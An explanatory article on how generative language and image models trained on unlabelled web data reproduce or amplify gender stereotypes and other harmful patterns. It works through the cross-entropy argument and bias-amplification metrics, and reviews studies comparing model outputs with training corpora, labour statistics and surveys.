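# How generative models that learn from unlabelled data amplify harmful patterns in it

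## How a model learns from data that nobody has labelled

Generative models are computer programs that produce new text, images or sound resembling the examples they were trained on. The best known are large language models, which write text, and diffusion models, which make pictures. Both learn most of what they can do from huge amounts of material from the internet. Along with grammar, facts and artistic styles, they pick up stereotypes about who does which job, falsehoods that many people repeat, insults, and instructions for fraud. A model reproduces such a pattern if it shows it about as strongly as the training material does, and amplifies it if it shows it more strongly. Amplification is harder to explain than reproduction, because training scores a model on how well it matches its data, and exaggerating a pattern lowers that score.

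### Data that supplies its own answers

In supervised learning, a person labels every example with the right answer, such as "cat" for a photograph or "spam" for an email. Self-supervised learning doesn't need these labels because the answers come from the data itself. Many researchers count self-supervised learning as a form of unsupervised learning.

A language model learns by predicting the next word. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model, a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, receives a run of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The software then computes a penalty, the loss, which is larger the less probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It adjusts each number slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller, and repeats this over the whole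 body of text, the corpus. Nobody has to supply the correct answers, because they are already in the text. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) reproduces the lines from nanoGPT, a small open-source language model, in which the list of correct answers is the input text shifted by one token.

Developers call this first and largest stage of training "pretraining" and the resulting model a "base model". Pretraining does not distinguish between the pattern that "Paris" follows "the capital of France is" and the pattern that a slur follows the name of an ethnic group on certain forums, because both make the next token easier to predict.

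Image generators learn from a different task that also needs no human labels. Software adds random noise to a picture from the training set and has the model predict that noise. Because the software added the noise, it already has the correct answer. Over many pictures and strengths of noise, the model learns to turn a noisy image into a slightly cleaner one. To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise and applies the model repeatedly until a picture emerges. Most systems also give the model a caption, often text that already accompanied the picture on the web, so that a prompt can steer the result. The usual loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true noise. If a model minimised this loss perfectly and the noise removal were exact, it would generate each kind of picture as often as the training set contains it.

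### What people decide and what nobody checks

Developers train these models "without direct human oversight" only in the sense that they make their many decisions about a corpus in bulk rather than document by document. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give an unusually full account of this process for a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team chose the sources for a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled sites, make up 76% of the mix, and academic PDFs, program code, mathematical pages and Wikipedia supply the rest. Software then filtered 252.6 billion web documents, dropping those on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, those that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols, and those not in English. That left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion,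 which a person looking at one per second without a break would need about three centuries to get through.

A small classifier sorted the surviving pages into 24 topics, and another scored each page for quality. The team used the scores to decide which pages to discard and which to repeat, up to seven times. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines quality narrowly, as a page's usefulness for pretraining as predicted by a classifier. This prediction is a stand-in for later benchmark scores and doesn't measure the document's merit. The Olmo classifier's examples of good text came largely from collections of questions, answers and chatbot conversations. A clear, well-organised explanation of something false could plausibly score well.

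*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that automated filters can also flag and remove legitimate writing in dialects such as African American English, which changes whose language the model learns from. Developers also have some reason to filter less. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a small random sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the tokens. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more, given enough training, reached a lower loss on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered one. The experiment measured how well the models predicted text, which is what pretraining optimises, but not how they would treat a user.

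People choose the data sources, write the rules for filtering them and adjust how much of each to include. But no one reads every example or tells the model which patterns reflect knowledge and which reflect prejudice.

### Four kinds of unwanted pattern

The patterns developers want to avoid passing on fall roughly into four kinds. Stereotypes tie a group to a role or trait, as when most surgeons in a corpus are men. Popular falsehoods are errors that many people repeat, such as the claim that microwave ovens cause cancer by altering DNA. Abusive language includes racist posts and calls for violence. Harmful conduct covers text that teaches or acts out wrongdoing, such as a step-by-step guide to financial fraud.

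*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much of this material web corpora contain. GPT-4 Omni, an OpenAI model, sorted three million pages into safe pages, pages that discuss a harm (such as a news report on a riot) and pages that promote one, which the paper calls toxic. Toxic pages made up 4.1% of Common Crawl, 2.1% of C4 and 3.9% of FineWeb; other teams had already filtered the last two. About half of the toxic pages in Common Crawl were sexual. Pages promoting misinformation and other ideological harm made up 0.2% to 0.6% of all pages, and pages promoting illegal activity 0.7% to 0.9%. On 491 pages that experts had labelled, GPT-4 Omni caught 79% of the toxic pages overall but only 57% of the ideologically harmful ones.

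In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) made a narrower count, of extremist and hateful text. They drew 200,000 documents at random from Dolma, the open corpus used to train earlier Olmo models. Language models flagged candidates, another model rechecked them, and an expert read 30 of those that remained, finding ten extremist texts and six of hate speech. From this, Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that about one document in 2,000 is extremist or hateful. They treat the figure as a lower bound because they could not recheck the documents the first models had not flagged. Thirty texts is a small sample, but Dolma has some five billion documents excluding code, so even if the estimate were ten times too high, the corpus would still contain hundreds of thousands of extremist or hateful documents.

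Counts of this sort almost entirely miss stereotypes like the one about surgeons. A sentence in which a surgeon is a man is unobjectionable on its own, and the pattern lies in the proportion of such sentences across millions of pages. A filter that scores one page at a time cannot detect that proportion, but a model can learn it because its training objective works on frequencies.

### What the training objective rewards

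The loss used in pretraining is cross-entropy. Take a fixed run of preceding text, and write p(x) for the share of its occurrences in the corpus after which the next token is x. This share is a plain count: the number of times the text appears followed by x, divided by the number of times it appears at all. Write q(x) for the probability that the model gives to x. The loss on a single occurrence is −ln q(x), and the average loss is

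H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)

Adding and subtracting Σ p(x) ln p(x) splits this into two parts:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

The left-hand part is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the next token really is. It contains no q, so training cannot change it. The right-hand part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model, which is the sum Σ p(x) ln [q(x) / p(x)] with its sign reversed. Because ln t is at most t − 1 for any positive t, that sum is at most Σ q(x) − Σ p(x), which cannot exceed zero, so the divergence is never negative. It equals zero only when q and p agree on every token. Minimising cross-entropy therefore amounts to minimising this divergence, and so to matching the distribution of the data, as *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) points out.

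Suppose that in some corpus the words "the surgeon said that" come before "he" 70% of the time and before "she" 30% of the time, and before nothing else. A model that assigns 70% to "he" has an average loss of

−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.611

A model that has exaggerated the pattern and assigns 90% has an average loss of

−0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1 = 0.765

The exaggerating model does better whenever the text says "he", but not by enough to make up for the occasions when it says "she".

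| Probability given to "he" | Loss when the text has "he" | Loss when the text has "she" | Average loss | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 70% | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 | 0.154 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 4.605 | 1.389 | 0.778 |

Exaggeration raises the loss. A model that gave the two words equal probability would have a lower loss than the one that gives "he" 90%, and as the probability of "she" approaches zero, the average loss grows without limit. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes the loss as a measure of coverage because a low loss requires some probability on everything the data contains. Training also reduces the exaggeration. The slope of the loss with respect to the model's internal score for "he" is q − p, here 0.9 − 0.7, and since that is positive, each training step lowers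 the score.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a general version of the point in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If the outputs to which a model assigns more than some threshold probability have a different total share under the model than in the data, multiplying their probabilities by a constant slightly above or below one would reduce the loss, so the model has not finished minimising it. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that pretraining should be expected to make such corrections if the model can easily learn them.

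A model that learned the distribution of its training data perfectly, and was sampled without altering that distribution, would reproduce a pattern without amplifying it. If a model's output has "he" after "surgeon" 90% of the time when its corpus has it 70% of the time, something besides the pattern in the corpus must be contributing to the increase.

### How closely real models match their data

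Real base models come close enough to this ideal for the argument to matter. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. When base models answered in a word or a sentence, their confidence was a good guide to their accuracy. Among questions where about 70% of a model's sampled answers agreed, the answer they shared was right about 70% of the time. These questions have correct answers, so the results apply to stereotypes only by analogy.

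*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) makes a more direct comparison, between the predictions of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and counts from their training corpus. It uses total variation distance, the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance is 0.20 between the 70% and 90% surgeon models. For a fifth of the sampled strings it was below 0.006, and agreement generally improved with model size. A long tail of strings fit badly. Many of these occur only once or twice in the corpus, so their counts are a poor guide. The surprising ones were frequent strings with many possible continuations. In the examples of these that the paper prints, the model spreads its probability more widely than the corpus does, which is the opposite of exaggeration. The models are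 small by current standards and the sample was not about social groups, but the results give no sign that base models generally exaggerate patterns in their training data.

A model that reproduces its data faithfully can still look alarming, because its probabilities depend on the text that comes before. Mendu and colleagues gave six base models the openings of passages from web pages. They classed 76% of the results as toxic after toxic openings and just under 10% after safe ones. Both figures are higher than the 2% to 4% of toxic pages in a typical corpus, but this doesn't by itself show amplification, because a perfect copy of the corpus would also continue a hateful page hatefully. The team also ended each opening at the point where a toxic continuation was most likely, and labelled the opening and continuation together.

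### Where a further cause could act

There are four stages between raw text and the words that reach a reader: pretraining, post-training, sampling, and the reuse of output as data. The cross-entropy argument does not fully hold at any of them.

Pretraining falls short of the ideal because no real model has unlimited capacity, data or training time. The loss is also an average over the whole corpus, so local errors add little to it. If the surgeon phrase turns up once in a million tokens, a model that assigns a probability of 90% instead of 70% raises its average loss by about 0.00000015. A model could have a great many distortions of that size and still have a loss close to the lowest possible.

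Post-training covers everything done to the base model afterwards. For Olmo 3, this meant fine-tuning on example responses, then training on pairs of better and worse responses, then reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and receives a reward for good ones. Fine-tuning still uses cross-entropy, but trains the model to match a new and much smaller dataset. The other two stages do not train the model to match a dataset. Xie and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning shifts probability towards whatever earns more reward, however rare or common it was in the corpus, and that repeated updates can turn a slight advantage into near-certainty. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the match between confidence and accuracy seen in base models broke down in instruction-tuned ones.

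Sampling turns a model's probabilities into text or images. If a model gives "he" a probability of 70%, sampling at exactly that probability would produce "he" 70% of the time, while always taking the most probable word would produce it every time from the same model. Common settings such as temperature and guidance also change the proportions. In training, a model always predicts one token after real text, but in use it must continue from its own output. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* identifies the build-up of errors over long passages as a main reason why generated text drifts from the statistics of real text.

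Model output then becomes training data, sometimes by accident, when it ends up on the web, and sometimes by design. After the main pretraining run, Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on a further 100 billion selected tokens, more than half of which came from sources that they label synthetic. This can be a problem for the developer, because a model minimises cross-entropy by matching the proportions in its training data, including any skew that an earlier model introduced. If an earlier model wrote "he" 90% of the time and its text fills the new corpus, the new model minimises its loss by also writing "he" 90% of the time.

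## How to tell amplification from reproduction

A model amplifies a pattern when the pattern appears more strongly in its output than in a baseline. Researchers use the training data, real-world statistics, or the answers of people who do the same task as the baseline, and the choice can change whether the same output counts as amplification. Suppose that 75% of the surgeons in a model's stories are men. If 70% of the surgeons in its training data are men, the model has amplified the pattern. If 80% of the country's surgeons are men, it has understated the real imbalance. If volunteers who write the same stories also make 75% of their surgeons men, the model matches them.

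Wang and Russakovsky (2021) showed this on real output in *Directional Bias Amplification*. They used FitBERT, a tool that fills blanks in sentences using the early language model BERT, to fill in pronouns in sentences about occupations. They then scored the same pronoun choices against four baselines. A positive score means that the link between gender and occupation is stronger in the output than in the baseline.

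| Baseline | Score |
|---|---|
| "He" and "she" equally often | 0.137 |
| "He", "she" and "they" equally often | 0.091 |
| English Wikipedia, part of BERT's training data | 0.037 |
| US labour statistics for 2016 | −0.125 |

The model slightly exaggerates the link compared with Wikipedia, though the error margin (0.031) is almost as large as the score. It understates the link compared with the US workforce. Equal shares are an ideal that doesn't describe any actual text or workforce, so a departure from them shows that the output is skewed but doesn't show that the model made anything worse.

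The right baseline depends on the question. An employer who wants to replace human recruiters with a model should compare the model with those recruiters. A publisher who worries that generated pictures will mislead schoolchildren should compare the pictures with labour statistics. A researcher who wants to know whether a model exaggerates patterns in its training data, despite being trained to match them, should compare its output with those data. Few studies do this, partly because developers of commercial models rarely release their training data.

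### Turning counts into a score

The usual way of measuring amplification goes back to Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), who in *Men Also Like Shopping* studied software that labels photographs. Given a picture, the software names the activity and the person doing it, such as "cooking" and "woman". For an activity o and a group g, write c(o, g) for the number of pictures that show the two together. The bias score is the group's share of the activity:

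b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

The sum runs over all groups g′, here men and women. Zhao and colleagues calculated the score from human labels on the training pictures, and again from the software's labels on new pictures. For each activity, they took the majority group in training and subtracted its training score from its score in the software's labels. The mean amplification is the average of these differences over all activities.

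Men did the cooking in 33% of the training pictures of cooking but in only 16% of the software's labels, so the women's share rose from 67% to 84%, an amplification of 17 percentage points. Amplification averaged 5.0 points across 212 activities, although fewer than half of them showed any. It averaged 3.6 points in a similar system that labelled objects.

This is consistent with the argument that a model minimises its loss by matching its data. The software was supervised, and it gave only the highest-scoring combination of labels for each picture. When a picture is too blurry to show who is cooking, the best guess is always "woman", because most cooks in the training set are women. The same thing happens when a language model always picks its most probable word.

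Wang and Russakovsky reanalysed the object labels and found that the 2017 formula also has flaws. One is that it doesn't account for how common each group is overall. The pictures showed about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men appeared in 56% of the pictures with an oven, which is lower than their share of the data as a whole, but the formula still counts ovens as a male object. The software then labelled even fewer of the people near ovens as men. This strengthened the association between women and ovens, but the formula gave a 10-point fall in bias.

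Another flaw in the formula is that it doesn't show which label influenced which. Men's share of the pictures with keyboards rose from 70% to 83%. The software might have detected too many keyboards near men, or labelled too many people near keyboards as men. The separate error rates suggest the problem was the gender labels, because the software missed keyboards in pictures of men. It also labelled 75.6% of people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off for "man" so that the totals agreed, the overall amplification fell from 4.0 points (by their calculation) to 0.1. Almost all of the apparent increase in the link between gender and objects therefore came from the software labelling too many people as men overall.

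Their replacement measures each direction separately. Write A for a group and T for a task or occupation. The effect of the occupation on the group is

D(T→A) = P(model gives A, given T) − P(A in the data, given T)

and the effect of the group on the occupation, D(A→T), swaps the two letters. If A and T occur together in the training data more often than chance would predict, which means that P(A, T) is greater than P(A) × P(T), the difference counts as it stands. Otherwise its sign is reversed, so that making a rare combination rarer also counts as amplification. The score is the average over all pairs. With a language model, the two directions correspond to two kinds of prompt. "The surgeon said that" tests how the occupation affects the pronoun, and "She works as a" tests how the pronoun affects the occupation.

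Studies of generative models mostly use simpler formulas. Let T now be the percentage of women in the training data for some occupation, and G the percentage in the generated output. One option is to average the plain difference, G − T, over all occupations. Another is to average the change in distance from an even split:

|G − 50| − |T − 50|

These measure different things, as an invented example with two occupations shows.

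| Women's share, from data to output | Average of G − T | Average change in distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses 80% to 90%, surgeons 30% to 20% | 0 | +10 |
| Nurses 80% to 70%, surgeons 30% to 20% | −10 | 0 |

In the top row, both stereotypes grow stronger, but the plain difference shows no change because the two shifts cancel out. In the bottom row, women become rarer everywhere, which weakens one stereotype and strengthens the other, and the distance formula shows no change. Researchers who report only one of these averages can mistake a general shift towards men for stronger stereotypes, or overlook stronger stereotypes.

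### Stable Diffusion and its captions

In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024) compared Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, with its training data from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 images from each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and compared these with 500 randomly chosen training images whose captions named the occupation. They used an automatic classifier to sort the faces in both sets into men and women, and discarded any image where the classifier's confidence was below 90%. They used the distance formula and left out occupations where the majority gender differed between the training and generated images.

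Stable Diffusion appeared to amplify the gender imbalance in its training images by an average of 12.57 percentage points. For example, women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images but only 10% of those in the generated ones.

But almost 60% of the captions stated the person's gender, while none of the prompts did, and captions mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Among training images of mechanics, 68% of those showing women had a gender word in the caption, against 30% of those showing men. Suppose 20 out of 100 such images show women. Removing every image whose caption has a gender word would leave about 6 women and 56 men, so the women's share would fall from 20% to 10%. A prompt for "an engineer" resembles the captions that remain. When Seshadri and colleagues looked only at training images whose captions had no gender word, 10% of the engineers were women, the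 same as in the generated images.

Captions and prompts also differed in meaning. Captions containing "president" often referred to the heads of companies or sports organisations, but the generated presidents looked like national leaders, often American ones. The team therefore also used a separate language model to select the 500 captions for each occupation that were closest to the prompt in wording and meaning.

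| What the team compared | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Prompts with random captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Prompts with captions that have no gender words | 8.66 |
| Prompts with the most similar captions | 6.76 |
| Prompts with similar captions that have no gender words | 4.35 |
| Captions with images generated from those same captions | 0.68 |

Matching the captions to the prompts removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification. The remaining 0.68 slightly understates the model's amplification, because many of those captions state the gender and the model follows such an instruction 98% of the time. Among captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points. Rewording the captions gave similar results, so memorised captions don't fully explain the close match.

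The remaining 4.35 points varied a lot between prompts. The figure was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" an occupation, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". Averages can hide large effects of prompt wording. For example, women made up 9% of attorneys in portrait photos and 65% of attorneys "at work". Some of the remainder may reflect differences between captions and prompts that the matching missed, and some may be real amplification.

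A model whose training images of engineers are 25% women produces women only about 10% of the time when asked for a photo of an engineer. Comparing its output only with training images whose captions match the prompt doesn't change what users get, but it helps explain why they get it. The model learns which kinds of pictures go with which kinds of captions, and captions that say simply "engineer" mostly go with pictures of men. The model reproduces the pattern in that part of the data, but amplifies the pattern in all its training images of engineers. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of research on bias in image generators, still uses the uncorrected comparison of 10% with 25% as its example of amplification.

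Another way around the problem is to use no prompts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained generators on two collections of pictures that people had already labelled, one of celebrity faces and one of clothes, but left out the labels. They then used the same classifier to label 10,000 generated pictures and a held-out part of the real ones, and compared how often each attribute appeared in the two sets.

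For attributes that are clearly present or absent, the share changed by an average of 0.71 points for faces and 0.98 for clothes. For attributes that come in degrees, it changed by 3.25 points for faces and 4.73 for clothes. These averages count both patterns that weakened and patterns that strengthened, so the average amplification cannot be larger than these figures. Zhang and colleagues link the bigger changes to the classifier. When many pictures lie close to its cut-off between "yes" and "no", a slight difference in how the generated pictures look moves many of them across. The experiment did not use guidance, a common setting that makes images follow a prompt more closely but vary less. *How sampling exaggerates what a model has learned* covers such settings, including the experiments in *How I Met Your Bias* (2025).

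### A language model and its corpus

The most direct comparison for text is in *How Far Can Bias Go?* by Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), who studied OLMo 7B, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, and its training corpus, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved 100,000 documents from Dolma and counted how often the occupation appeared in the same sentence as female words such as "she" and "mother" or male words such as "he" and "father". Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones.

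The team then gave the base model 23 sentence openings per occupation, such as "On a typical day, the plumber" and "The negligent plumber fails at". They generated 50 continuations of each under four sampling settings. Repeating this with two post-trained versions of the model brought the total to just over three million texts. They counted a text as male or female only if all its gendered words agreed, and discarded the rest.

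Thaler and colleagues calculate an amplification score by subtracting the percentage of women in the corpus, Dolma, from the percentage in the model's output. The base model's average score was −8.52, so the share of women was 8.52 percentage points lower in its output than in Dolma. They call positive scores amplification and negative ones "de-amplification". Those names fit the share of women but are misleading for bias, because most occupations in Dolma already lean male, and a negative score for those occupations means that the output leans further male. They also report the average distance from an even split, which rose from 25 points in the corpus to 35 in the base model's output, so both measures indicate a stronger imbalance.

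The pattern otherwise followed the corpus closely, and occupations with more women in Dolma generally had more in the output. The share of women fell most in farming, fishing and forestry (15.7 points) and least in healthcare support (2.2). It rose by 2.7 points in cleaning work, which includes homemakers and housekeepers.

Sampling settings made little difference. Women were under-represented under all four, three of which favoured likelier words in various ways. The fourth drew words at exactly the probabilities the model gave them, so a preference for likely words during sampling cannot be the whole cause of the gap. The choice of setting and the type of prompt together explained less than 3% of the variation in the share of women. This is weaker evidence, because occupations differ so much that a low figure is partly to be expected. Even a shift of several points would explain little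 of the variation.

The gap may not be amplification. Counting the gendered words that appear in the same sentence as "plumber" is a rough way to find out the plumber's gender. In "The plumber told her that the boiler was broken", "her" refers to the customer. Counting such words can make the corpus look more gender-balanced than its descriptions of workers are.

The two figures also use different counting rules. The corpus figure is a count of shared sentences, while the output figure is a count of whole texts in which every gendered word agrees. Requiring agreement can create a skew by itself. Suppose every text has two gendered words, and each is independently male 70% of the time. Counting words gives 70% male. But both words are male in 49% of texts and female in 9%, so 84% of the texts that meet the agreement rule are male. In real writing, the gendered words in a text usually refer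 to the same person, so the effect would be smaller, but still in the same direction as the result.

The prompts also differ from many passages in Dolma, the same problem Seshadri and colleagues found with captions. "On a typical day, the plumber" doesn't indicate gender, whereas Dolma includes sentences about "a female plumber" and sentences in which a name or an earlier line has already indicated the person's gender. A fairer baseline would use only passages in Dolma that resemble the prompts and record which gendered word comes next. Izzo's comparison of models with their corpus worked in roughly this way and found no general exaggeration, but it didn't look at gender. In the image study, matching removed two thirds of a 12.57-point gap. Nobody knows how much of the 8.52 points would remain after the same matching.

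The post-trained versions moved the other way. Women were 10.5 points more common than in Dolma after fine-tuning on example responses, and 27.1 points more common after further training on pairs of better and worse answers. The example responses were more balanced than the corpus, with 39% female words, and the preferred answers were more balanced than the rejected ones. But Thaler and colleagues had to use different prompts for these versions, such as "Describe a specific person who is a plumber", so some of the change may come from the wording. Occupations also partly kept their order. In the most heavily post-trained version, women gained 52 points in the sciences but only 10 in construction.

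### Comparing images with the workforce

Many researchers report amplification without examining the training data. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) tested four versions of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations. They used five prompts per occupation and generated 20 images per prompt with each version, for a total of 8,000 images. A classifier labelled the people in the images as men or women. For each occupation, Gupta and Brown then subtracted the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' percentage of women from the percentage in the images, and called the difference the "amplification gap".

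| Model | Average gap (points) | Average distance from an even split (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | −27.1 | 28.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | −27.6 | 31.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | −31.2 | 32.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | −20.4 | 29.1 |

These gaps are too large to be explained by chance or by occasional mislabelled faces. In US statistics, 82% of social workers are women, but in images from version 2.1 only 22% are. Women make up 48% of scientists in the workforce, but between 1% and 18% in the images. Some job titles don't match the statistical categories exactly. For example, "cleaner" could mean a janitor (29% women) or a housekeeper (89%), but both figures are above the 8% to 20% in the images.

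This shows that the images misrepresent the US workforce, but not that the models exaggerate their training data. Gupta and Brown never examined those data, which could already contain the imbalance. Photographs on the web come from many countries and decades, and stock agencies and news editors choose them for reasons that have little to do with employment statistics. If 22% of the social workers in suitable training images were women, a model that drew 22% would match its data exactly and still differ from the US workforce by 60 points.

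Baselines can differ widely, as they do for engineers. Women are 16% of engineers in US statistics. Seshadri and colleagues found that the share of women was 25% in LAION images with "engineer" in the caption, 10% in the subset whose captions had no gender word, and 10% in the generated images. The generated share is therefore 6 points below the workforce share, 15 points below the share in the full set of training images, and equal to the share in the subset, whose captions most resemble the prompt.

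The gaps also don't show that gender stereotypes grew stronger. Across historically female occupations, 57.6% of the images showed men. Teachers are 74% women in the workforce but 17% in images from version 2.1, which reverses the usual stereotype of teaching as women's work. Under the distance formula, the labour statistics that Gupta and Brown list are an average of 31 points from an even split, and the average for the images ranges from 28.9 to 32.5. The images are therefore about as unbalanced as the workforce on average, but the imbalance favours men much more often. The workforce figures for the 20 occupations average about 50% women, while the images range from 19% to 30%.

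### Comparing models with people and surveys

The broadest claims about amplification concern human judgement. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) write that language models are "not just mirrors but amplifiers of bias". They say that effects are typically stronger in model output than in either the training data or the people who produced it, and conclude that cleaner data alone won't solve the problem.

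They cite five studies for this claim, but their own descriptions of the studies give little support to the part about training data. They describe two, on cognitive dissonance and on moral decisions, as showing exaggeration relative to human data. They say a third, on African American English, found that the models' stereotypes were more negative than anything people today willingly express. Seshadri and colleagues list a fourth, a 2023 study of image generators by Bianchi and colleagues, among those that use real-world statistics and don't examine the training data.

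A model can be more biased than the volunteers in an experiment and still reproduce its corpus accurately. Volunteers know they are being watched, and they are mostly contemporary adults giving their own opinions, while a corpus also contains old books, anonymous forum posts and dialogue written for villains. Marin-Llobet and colleagues doubt that cleaner data would be enough for other reasons: some models prefer text written by other models, and some develop biases about invented groups that no corpus mentions. If so, those biases are new, which is a different problem from exaggerating a pattern already in the data.

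Models also differ from the real world in ways other than amplification. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) compared ten open models, all post-trained to follow instructions, with three large US surveys. The surveys covered marijuana use and diabetes among white people and minorities, and income among men and women. Plečko gave the models a person's characteristics, such as a white woman aged 24, and had them write a short story that mentioned the person's education, income and marijuana use. Another language model then extracted these details from the stories, and it agreed with a human reader in 96% of the cases checked.

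The analysis splits each gap between groups into three parts. For marijuana, the direct effect is the difference that remains between white and minority people of the same age, sex, education and income. The indirect effect works through education and income. The spurious effect comes from the groups' differences in age and sex. Plečko calculated all three effects three times, with the model supplying first only the outcome, then the outcome with education and income, and finally every characteristic. With three surveys, this gives 27 effects per model. An effect counts as amplified if it is larger than in the survey and in the same direction, dampened if it is smaller but in the same direction, and reversed if it is in the opposite direction.

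Individual models amplified 15% to 44% of the effects, dampened 30% to 59% and reversed 7% to 44%. On average, the ten models amplified about a third, dampened just under half and reversed a fifth. The reversals could be harmful too. In the survey, minorities were 3.8 points less likely than comparable white people to use marijuana every month, but in stories by Google's Gemma 3 27B they were 4.3 points more likely to.

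Some of these labels mean little, because three of the nine effects in the surveys are too small to distinguish from zero. The indirect effect on marijuana use, for instance, is 0.2 points with a margin of error of 0.7. Almost any effect in a model's stories would count as an amplification or a reversal of an effect that small. And because the baseline is again the real world, the labels don't show whether a model departed from its training data. Gemma's stories about marijuana contradict the survey, but they could still accurately reproduce a stereotype common in its training data.

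## Why training favours frequent and easily learned patterns

Training brings a model closer to its data but stops before the match is perfect. The remaining errors are systematic because the model learns frequent and simple patterns before rare and complicated ones. Where it hasn't learned a specific pattern, it uses a more general one. This can exaggerate a stereotype, weaken it, or leave the overall proportions right while getting individual people wrong.

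### Short patterns come first

The simplest patterns in text are n-grams, which are sequences of n words. A prediction from single-word frequencies uses no context, a prediction from word pairs uses only the preceding word, and a prediction from five-word sequences uses the preceding four. For example, a model might have to predict the pronoun that follows "Maria Lopez operated for nine hours. Afterwards the surgeon said that".

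| Context used | What the prediction can reflect |
|---|---|
| None | How common "he" and "she" are in the corpus |
| "that" | Which pronouns tend to follow "that" |
| "the surgeon said that" | Which pronouns the corpus uses for surgeons |
| The whole passage | That this surgeon is called Maria |

Suppose the corpus has "he" for 70% of surgeons, and a model has learned everything in the table except the last row. It will write "he" 70% of the time for Maria and for a surgeon called Carlos. Its overall rate of "he" will match the corpus, so a count of pronouns would show no amplification. But the model will use the wrong pronoun for 70% of the women and only 30% of the men.

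Language models seem to learn in roughly the order of the table. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined 1,418 snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, saved at different points in training. It compared each model's predictions with n-gram probabilities from that model's training corpus. The predictions came to resemble the frequencies of single words first, then of word pairs, then of longer sequences up to five words, the longest tested. The order was the same in transformers, the design behind most current language models, and in two alternative designs.

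Smaller models stayed closer to the short patterns throughout training. Even late in training, models gave common words more probability than the five-word sequences alone would predict. This is some evidence of a lasting tendency to favour frequent words, but the tendency may be partly justified. Many five-word sequences occur only a few times, so their counts are unreliable, and a good predictor should give some weight to how common a word is in general. The study also left sentences likely to be toxic out of its tests and didn't examine social groups.

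Earlier work found the same order in image classifiers. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained one network on real photographs in ten categories and an identical one on artificial images that matched each category only in its average image and in how strongly each pair of pixel values varied together. The two networks were equally accurate on real photographs for about the first 50 training steps. When the artificial images were more realistic, the networks stayed equally accurate for 1,000 to 2,000 steps.

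*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on artificial text generated only from the frequencies of single tokens (words or parts of words) or of token pairs. The models predicted this text best after roughly 64 to 256 training steps, then got worse at it until about step 1,000 as they learned longer patterns. Most later improved again, probably because they had learned to infer a passage's statistics from the passage itself.

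Belrose and colleagues also suggest a reason for the order. For a single input x with average μ, the average loss L expands into a series:

E[L(x)] = L(μ) + L″(μ) E[(x − μ)²] / 2 + L‴(μ) E[(x − μ)³] / 6 + …

The first term in the series depends only on the average of the data, the next on its spread, and later ones on finer details. The divisors grow quickly (2, 6, 24), so the finer details contribute little to the loss until the network responds strongly to them. For text, Belrose and colleagues prove that the corresponding quantities are n-gram frequencies. They offer the series as motivation and don't prove that every network must learn in this order. A simpler reason to expect this order is that every "he" in the corpus strengthens the general tendency to predict "he", but only those that follow "surgeon" strengthen the link between the two words.

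The short patterns remain after a model has learned longer ones. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for the smallest part of a trained model that could predict the next token from the current one alone. They searched for parameters they could set to zero while leaving the rest unchanged. About 10 million parameters were enough, whatever the size of the model. In a model with a billion parameters, 0.17% of them (not counting those that represent individual tokens) produced predictions that correlated at 0.96 with token-pair statistics.

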